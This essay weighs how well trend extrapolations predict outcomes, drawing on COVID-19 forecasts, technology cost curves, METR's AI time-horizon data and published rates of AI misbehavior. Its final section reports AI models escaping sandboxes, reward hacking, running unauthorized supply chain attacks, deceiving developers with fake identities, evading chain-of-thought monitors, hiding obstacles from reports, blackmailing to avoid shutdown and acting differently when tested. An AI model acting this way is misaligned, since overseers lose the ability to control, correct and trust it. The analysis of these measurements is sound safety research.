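In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies and individuals submitted forecasts, which the Hub archived before the outcomes were known. By May 2022 the archive held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

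*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Teams submitted prediction intervals as well as central forecasts, and the score penalized intervals that were too wide or missed the actual count. A baseline model predicted that deaths would stay at the latest weekly level.

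Forecast errors grew quickly with the horizon and were about 76 percent larger at four weeks than at one week. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state had errors about three to four times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. The baseline's error grew even faster, nearly doubling between one week and four, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with only 11 at one week.

The Hub also combined all eligible forecasts into an ensemble, which had 39 percent less error than the baseline and was more accurate overall than any single model. For a given state and week, the ensemble was the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Combining forecasts cancels errors in different directions, but not errors that most models share. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, both the individual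 models and the ensemble generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

IHME, whose first bell-curve forecasts had been poor, took part with a later model. The later model's error was 21 percent below the baseline's, but its 95 percent intervals contained the actual count only 59 percent of the time.

COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, most for individual counties. For states and territories, only 7 of 22 teams beat a baseline that predicted no change. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual count. Repeated failures of this kind led the CDC to stop publishing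 case forecasts in December 2021.

Forecasters also had trouble predicting when a wave would peak. Lopez and colleagues found that teams predicted rising cases more often for weeks near a peak than for weeks when cases were rising. Forecasters of deaths could use case counts as an early warning of a change, because people usually test positive some time before they die, but forecasters of cases had no signal as reliable.

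### Short forecasts and turning points

The case histories make short extrapolations look less reliable than they are. Costs that have fallen for several years usually keep falling for a few more, and a damped trend is a reasonable forecast for many business series. The famous failures mostly involved longer forecasts or predictions of a peak or final total. Some of the forecasters who failed were accurate at first, as Chen and colleagues were with their five-day forecast of new American COVID-19 cases.

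In both the large tests and the case histories, a method that always continues the latest trend fails when growth starts or stops. It still gets a good average score because most weeks or years resemble the ones before. Yet someone planning hospital beds may care most about the turning points. Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring only those points would favor a model that constantly predicted dramatic changes and was usually wrong.

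In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for this forecast. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy. The price of a solar module can keep halving, but solar's share of energy use cannot exceed 100 percent, and the growth of such a share usually slows long before it reaches that limit.

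### Which series enter a collection

The technology tests avoid the selection bias of famous stories but have others. Researchers included the series they could find, and people seldom keep long price records for a product that failed. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. Yearly production in their collection rarely fell by much, which suggests that few of the technologies were in decline. An analyst who hindcasts from the sixth year of such a series is working with a technology that survived for years afterward, whereas someone forecasting a new technology can't know whether it will survive.

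Farmer and Lafond also selected series by their outcome. They dropped the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, judging this from the complete series, including years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 percent a year. A forecaster at the start of that series could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the remaining 53 technologies and got similar results, but this check cannot show how including the other 13 would have changed them.

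Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, which limits the variety of the sample. Farmer and Lafond explain that the chemical data stop abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972. Forecasts for those series were therefore not tested against the later oil shocks, which upset many energy forecasts. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, but Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally does not change the overall pattern.

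Farmer and Lafond's tests also use largely the same database as those of Nagy and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

Selection affects even forecasts recorded in advance, because teams decide when to take part. The team with the best overall record for COVID-19 cases submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. The remaining teams made some of their worst errors during those waves. Lopez and colleagues adjusted the scores for missing forecasts, but no adjustment can show how the top team would have done had it continued.

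## Extrapolations of AI capability since 2025

Since early 2025, several research groups have published growth rates for the abilities of AI models, and these rates can already be checked against newer models. The best-known rate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2025, it estimated that the length of software tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Within a year, the measured length was nearly four times what that rate implied. An S-curve fitted to the same data was further off.

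### METR's time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, which may differ greatly from the time the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

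p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. (This is a logistic curve too, but it describes success at different task lengths, not growth over time.)

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against release dates. From GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, doubling every 207 days (95 percent interval, 166 to 240). At that pace, models would complete tasks that take a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Kwa and colleagues also saw signs that growth had sped up, since o3 lay above the trend line and the horizon doubled every 143 days among models from 2024.

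### The forecast after one year

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's revised figures put its time horizon at 60 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached about 190 minutes by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Between these two models, the horizon doubled about every 97 days.

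The forecast depends on the starting model and the rate, so the table tries some alternatives.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Measured value divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 207 days | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 106 minutes (top of its interval) | 207 days | 5.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 143 days | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
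| o3, 121 minutes (revised figure) | 207 days | 5.4 hours | 2.2 |

The measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon is also uncertain. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. All four forecasts are still too low after either adjustment, though by much less.

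METR also replaced its task suite in January 2026, but this raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon only from 56 to 60 minutes. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about 20 percent. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes this correction.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and allowed for uncertainty in how long people needed for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to faster workers, but this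 possible bias remains untested.

People who knew the data well also forecast too little growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, made predictions for the year. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The earlier growth rate implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 was more than halfway to that figure by February.

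The exponential forecast was too low because the growth rate itself increased, which a straight line on semilogarithmic paper cannot represent.

### How the starting year changes the rate

METR (2026) reported three doubling times when it released its new suite of 228 tasks. The last column of the table extrapolates each one from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

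| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

Random error alone is unlikely to explain these differences, because the 95 percent interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the process changed, and one who thinks it did will discard the older data and rely on a short series. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the first hint of a faster pace rested on only six models. It argues that the pace increased because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when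 this training will already take a sizable share of computing budgets.

Some of the acceleration came from the new tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The switch to the new suite lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which changes the quantity it is estimating.

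Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with the time people need. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may have exaggerated growth in those years. This cannot explain the later rise from one hour to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

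### S-curves fitted to the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed a "competing hypothesis" to exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were.

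The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, around June 2025. In the older METR figures, leading models released around then had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes. The curve passes close to them, so its ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include that model. The confidence interval for that estimate began at 110 minutes, so the estimate alone could not have ruled out the ceiling. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

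Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. Missing the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10 percent adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while missing the first GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by 100 percent adds only 29. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the newest models, and six years of earlier growth had little influence. Measured in minutes, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the two curves were fitted to minimize different errors.

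The main model of Ge and colleagues multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. The first curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They prove that a product of such curves can keep growing almost exponentially while new components take over from old ones, and then levels off once the last component does. Stine's chart of vehicle speeds had the same structure.

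The combined model stays close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026, then flattens. Opus 4.6 was far above both, which is evidence against the seven-month rate as well as the S-curves. The result does not refute the argument that growth will stop without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave that question to specialists. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

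The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that exponential growth must end, but objects to assuming that it ends at the moment of the analysis. He proposes that a forecaster who does not understand the process behind a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has lasted. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under his assumptions, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is 7/(7 + x), so the chance that it ends within two years is 22 percent.

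This rule's result also depends on the starting year. The faster pace began around 2024, so it was a little over two years old in May 2026, and the rule gives it a nearly even chance of ending within another two years. The rule also assumes that people came across METR's trend at a random moment, but they pay attention to it because it has lasted.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR does not use a logistic curve. As long as growth shows no sign of slowing, small changes in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". This is the weak identifiability that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

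### Cyberattack tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* included the same estimate. By February 2026 AISI had reduced the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

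Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend, and two models are too few to tell. Its figures also depend on the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the 4.7-month figure applies to tasks completed with 80 percent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

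A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research also found that the doubling time depends on the starting year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

### A steady rate on Epoch's index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Using data through December 2025, its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so this rate implies a best score of about 166 in early September 2026. The leading model at that time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167.

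This extrapolation succeeded over roughly the period in which METR's seven-month rate failed, but the two series do not necessarily contradict each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that they are essentially the same curve plotted on different vertical scales. If every doubling of the time horizon adds the same number of points to the index, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The successful forecast also started from the faster rate since 2024, while the failed one used a six-year average. AI capability has no natural unit, unlike barrels of oil or numbers of people, so whether its curve looks exponential, straight or S-shaped depends partly on the chosen scale.

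Unreleased models may be improving faster than public ones. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, progress was 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article, acknowledges that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement.

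Outsiders cannot properly check the claim because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers easily verified tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

### Predictions for single tasks

Averages over many tasks are smoother than results on any one of them. Developers train small models, measure how well they predict text, and use scaling laws to estimate how well a much larger model will. They also want to predict how the larger model will perform on particular tasks, such as arithmetic or answering questions.

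*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A developer who assumes a linear trend for a new task will therefore be wrong more often than right, although tasks that don't fit a linear trend may still be predictable with another kind of curve.

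*Small-Scale Experiments*, a review from August 2026, lists several ways in which performance on tasks departs from a steady trend. It can appear suddenly in large models, get worse as models grow, or fall and then recover. A carefully chosen measure of success removes some of this irregularity, but not all. The review also describes a more reliable relation, in which a model's error in predicting text corresponds closely to its ability on tasks, even when its size or design changes. This relation holds only if developers keep the training data the same between models.

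METR's average combines similarly uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older task suite. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the tests ran out

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. It suspects that many of the longest estimates are too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

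A shortage of long tasks can produce a false ceiling, much as a shortage of COVID-19 tests could. Once models solve nearly every task in the suite, a better model has little room to score higher, so the curve flattens even if abilities keep growing. Leaving out high scores because they are unreliable creates another bias. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper, follows METR's rule and omits models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend. Removing the highest-scoring models can make recent growth look slower than it was.

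Cheating caused a further problem in June 2026. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks.

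METR published an updated chart with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

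The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, that the trend already fails for ordinary work. He uses data from inside OpenAI on the length of real research tasks that models completed with 80 percent success. He finds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data come from actual work, which METR's automatically scored tasks represent poorly, but they cover only about four months and are therefore a weak basis for estimating a long-term growth rate.

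## Trends in AI alignment behavior across model generations

Some misbehavior rates have fallen steeply over recent model generations, while others have risen. In Anthropic's tests, the rate at which Claude models broke out of a restricted computing environment fell from 39 percent to about 3 percent between June and November 2026. Over three OpenAI models, the share of simulated security tests in which the model completed an attack outside its assignment rose from zero to 29 percent. Each of these series contains two to five models.

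### The published series

Developers report many of these rates in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates at which five Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to score well without doing the work.

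Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers AISI's simulations. A supply chain attack plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for how often its models went beyond an authorized target.

The last row of the table, on awareness of being tested, comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. Anthropic examines a model's internal states and counts the test transcripts in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice.

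| Behavior | Measured rates |
|---|---|
| Escaping a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21%; Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Reward hacking in computer-use tasks, despite instructions not to | Opus 4.6: 31.6%; Sonnet 4.6: 20.6%; Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Completing a simulated supply chain attack outside the assignment | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
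| Going beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Recognizing a test and acting on it | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.2: 43% |

Published trends are harder to find for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In 2025, Anthropic was somewhat concerned about sycophancy and misuse in every OpenAI model it audited except o3, but that was a single comparison. For deception, Anthropic's audits report average scores from 1 to 10, not misbehavior rates. Mythos Preview scored about 1.03 for going along with deception, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*.

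### The optimistic reading

Leike was worried before he was optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and most such models would blackmail someone in a test to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic eliminated most of this behavior before release. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo in early 2025, which he admits "didn't age well". Extrapolating from those models would have been too pessimistic.

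The improvement Leike describes appears in automated audits. One AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best overall measure available. He reports that simple remedies worked, including extra training examples and practice tasks aimed at blackmail and similar behavior. The rate of such behavior dropped to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same months, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

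Developers reported further gains in 2026. In July Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

Some people who expect the problem to get much harder accept much of this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way. The main disagreement is therefore whether the trend will continue in more capable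 models.

Even a falling misbehavior rate may not be enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that alignment has improved too slowly to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models. If the rate halves while people use the models four times as much, the number of incidents doubles.

### Reversals

Language models' scores on some tests have reversed direction before. In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected eleven tasks on which models did worse as they grew larger. Researchers at Google then tested models trained with up to five times as much computing power. On six tasks, performance fell at first but recovered in the largest models. On four it kept falling, and on one it improved throughout. A forecaster who extended the decline from the smaller models would have been wrong on most of the tasks, though many of them tested reasoning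 rather than misbehavior.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than Sol but less monitorable, meaning that an overseer was less able to detect misbehavior by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide.

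AISI and OpenAI measured similar behavior and found opposite trends. In OpenAI's test, the rate of going beyond the authorized target fell from 48 percent for Sol to zero for Astra. In AISI's simulations, the rate of completed attacks rose from 6.3 percent for Sol to 29.2 percent for Astra. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

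A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could have a higher rate without being more inclined to attack. Greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the earlier models. The test conditions matter too, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated.

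OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said in late September that the model was not good enough at staying within its scope and authorization, or at telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

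### The floor under a misbehavior rate

A forecaster looking at the sandbox results has to estimate where a falling rate will stop, much as Pearl and Reed had to estimate where a growing population would level off. The rate must stay between 0 and 100 percent, whereas nobody knew an upper limit for the American population.

The table uses three methods to extend two of the series, starting from two models per series. The first method repeats the latest change in percentage points, and the second repeats the latest ratio of the percentages. The third repeats the latest ratio of the odds, where the odds are the number of runs with misbehavior divided by the number without. This produces a logistic curve, which stays between 0 and 100 percent.

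| Method | Mythos 5.2, from Mythos 5 and 5.1 | One step further | Model after GPT-6 Astra, from Sol and Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change in points | 3% | −15% | 52% |
| Same ratio | 11% | 6% | 135% |
| Same ratio of odds | 10% | 4% | 72% |

Mythos 5.2 had a misbehavior rate of 3.1 percent, almost exactly what the straight line predicted, but the line's next value falls outside the possible range of 0 to 100 percent. That range rules out two of the nine forecasts but does little to narrow down the rest, because a rate can level off anywhere within it. The logistic forecast assumes that misbehavior will eventually disappear or become universal, and the data support neither assumption.

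In the latest sandbox results, the escape rate may have reached a floor at about 3 percent, or its decline may have paused. If each model tried each scenario once, Opus 5.5 escaped in about 59 of 1,800 and Mythos 5.2 in about 56. Random error alone would be about 0.8 points either way, so the difference of 0.2 points is too small to interpret.

A test can also limit how much improvement it can measure, as METR's suite did when it ran short of long tasks. The best possible score on Anthropic's audit scale is 1, so a model that already scores 1.03 can improve by only 0.03 points, however much better it becomes.

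### New training methods and designs

In Leike's account, the trend has already changed once and possibly twice. More reinforcement learning seems to have increased deception and cheating in models from late 2024 and early 2025, and training aimed at those behaviors then reduced them. A curve fitted to earlier models would have missed both changes, much as Hubbert's estimate of total recoverable oil left out shale.

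OpenAI may have begun another trend with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation without writing out its reasoning. The experts Fortune consulted feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to help create an industrywide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

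The comparison with shale is imperfect because AI developers choose their training methods and can test each model before release, whereas oil forecasters in 2007 could not test the effects of a drilling boom that had not happened. Chipmakers also designed each generation of their product. Moore could calculate how much unused space was left on a chip and predict when one source of growth would run out, but alignment researchers have no similar measure of how much more misbehavior a training method can remove.

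The sandbox series also combines two lines of models. Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often than Mythos 5.1, but about as often as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in between. Connecting all five results gives a smoother decline than following either line alone, just as Stine's chart of vehicle speeds looked smooth because he put airplanes and rockets on the same curve.

### Changed tests and unreleased models

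Developers revise their alignment tests almost as often as their models. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the models in its automated audit real computer tools in a sandbox, which *Section 4a* calls a major upgrade. OpenAI introduced a new suite of alignment tests with Astra. Scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable, as with AIDS case counts from before and after the definition changed in 1987.

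Developers can handle a change in test more easily than epidemiologists could handle a change in case definition. The CDC could not go back and examine everyone who had fallen ill under the old definition, but a company that has kept an older model can run the new test on it. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on its new suite. Such reruns make two neighboring generations comparable, but a long series also needs results from models that a company may have retired.

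Late reports made the AIDS epidemic appear to slow down before it did, and reduced monitorability could similarly make AI misbehavior appear less common than it is. If overseers detect some misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less will seem to misbehave less. Most of the missing AIDS reports eventually arrived, whereas undetected misbehavior may never be recorded.

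Choosing which models to release also creates a selection bias. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on the behavior that alignment tests are meant to measure. A chart of released models would therefore go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and show little change. Farmer and Lafond similarly left technologies that had not clearly improved out of their cost data. The published deception rate for Opus 4 also excludes its early versions, because it describes the model after Anthropic had corrected much of the problem. Rates at release therefore partly reflect a company's standard for release.

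Incidents outside the tests can change a developer's risk assessment even when its test results improve. Mythos 5.1 escaped the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5, yet Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during such evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk for the following version remains low.

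### Training against the measured behavior

Epidemic forecasts can prompt governments to act, and chipmakers used Moore's law as a timetable. Alignment tests affect what they measure more directly, because developers use them to decide what to train. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considers the risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, a forecast of misbehavior has to account for how hard people will try to prevent it, just as a forecast of oil demand depends on policy.

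A lockdown reduces infections whether or not anyone counts them, but training a model against a test may or may not reduce the underlying tendency. It may only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test. The blackmail results are consistent with either possibility. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but its researchers found other failures in a broader range of simulated workplaces. Models altered records, hid a change to code, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

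Leike replies that the audits agree with other evidence, including fixed sets of test questions, everyday experience and users' impressions. Training that worked only on the audit scenarios should not have improved all of these. But he gives no figures for them, and users seldom put a model in a position to commit serious sabotage.

Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 indicate that OpenAI is losing ground. The concern is reasonable, but he expects this effect and does not measure its size.

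AISI drew on previous incidents to design its attack simulations, and considers this a valuable way to find related failures. It says a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that how to do this is an open technical question. A series of test results can show a decline only in behaviors that someone has thought to test.

The auditing models are another possible source of error. A reader commenting on Leike's post warned that closely related models make the same mistakes, so one may not detect another's. Anthropic has partly addressed this. When it changed which model audited Mythos Preview, the trends in the scores stayed consistent, and it found no sign that its models favored themselves.

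### Models that recognize a test

The past cases are only a weak parallel for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. During the cattle plague, some owners hid sick animals from inspectors, which kept the official count too low. But the hidden animals still infected others, so the disease kept appearing in later counts. A model that behaves well in every test it can recognize would leave no similar evidence in its test results.

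A simple formula shows how the effect could distort a trend:

m = (1 − a) × u + a × w

The measured misbehavior rate depends partly on how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of runs when it does not recognize the test and in 5 percent when it does. If it recognizes 30 percent of tests, the measured rate is 22.5 percent. If a later model with the same two underlying rates recognizes 90 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 7.5 percent. The rate in real use is closer to the rate for unrecognized tests. That rate cannot be calculated from only the measured rate and the share of tests recognized, because the rate for recognized tests is also unknown.

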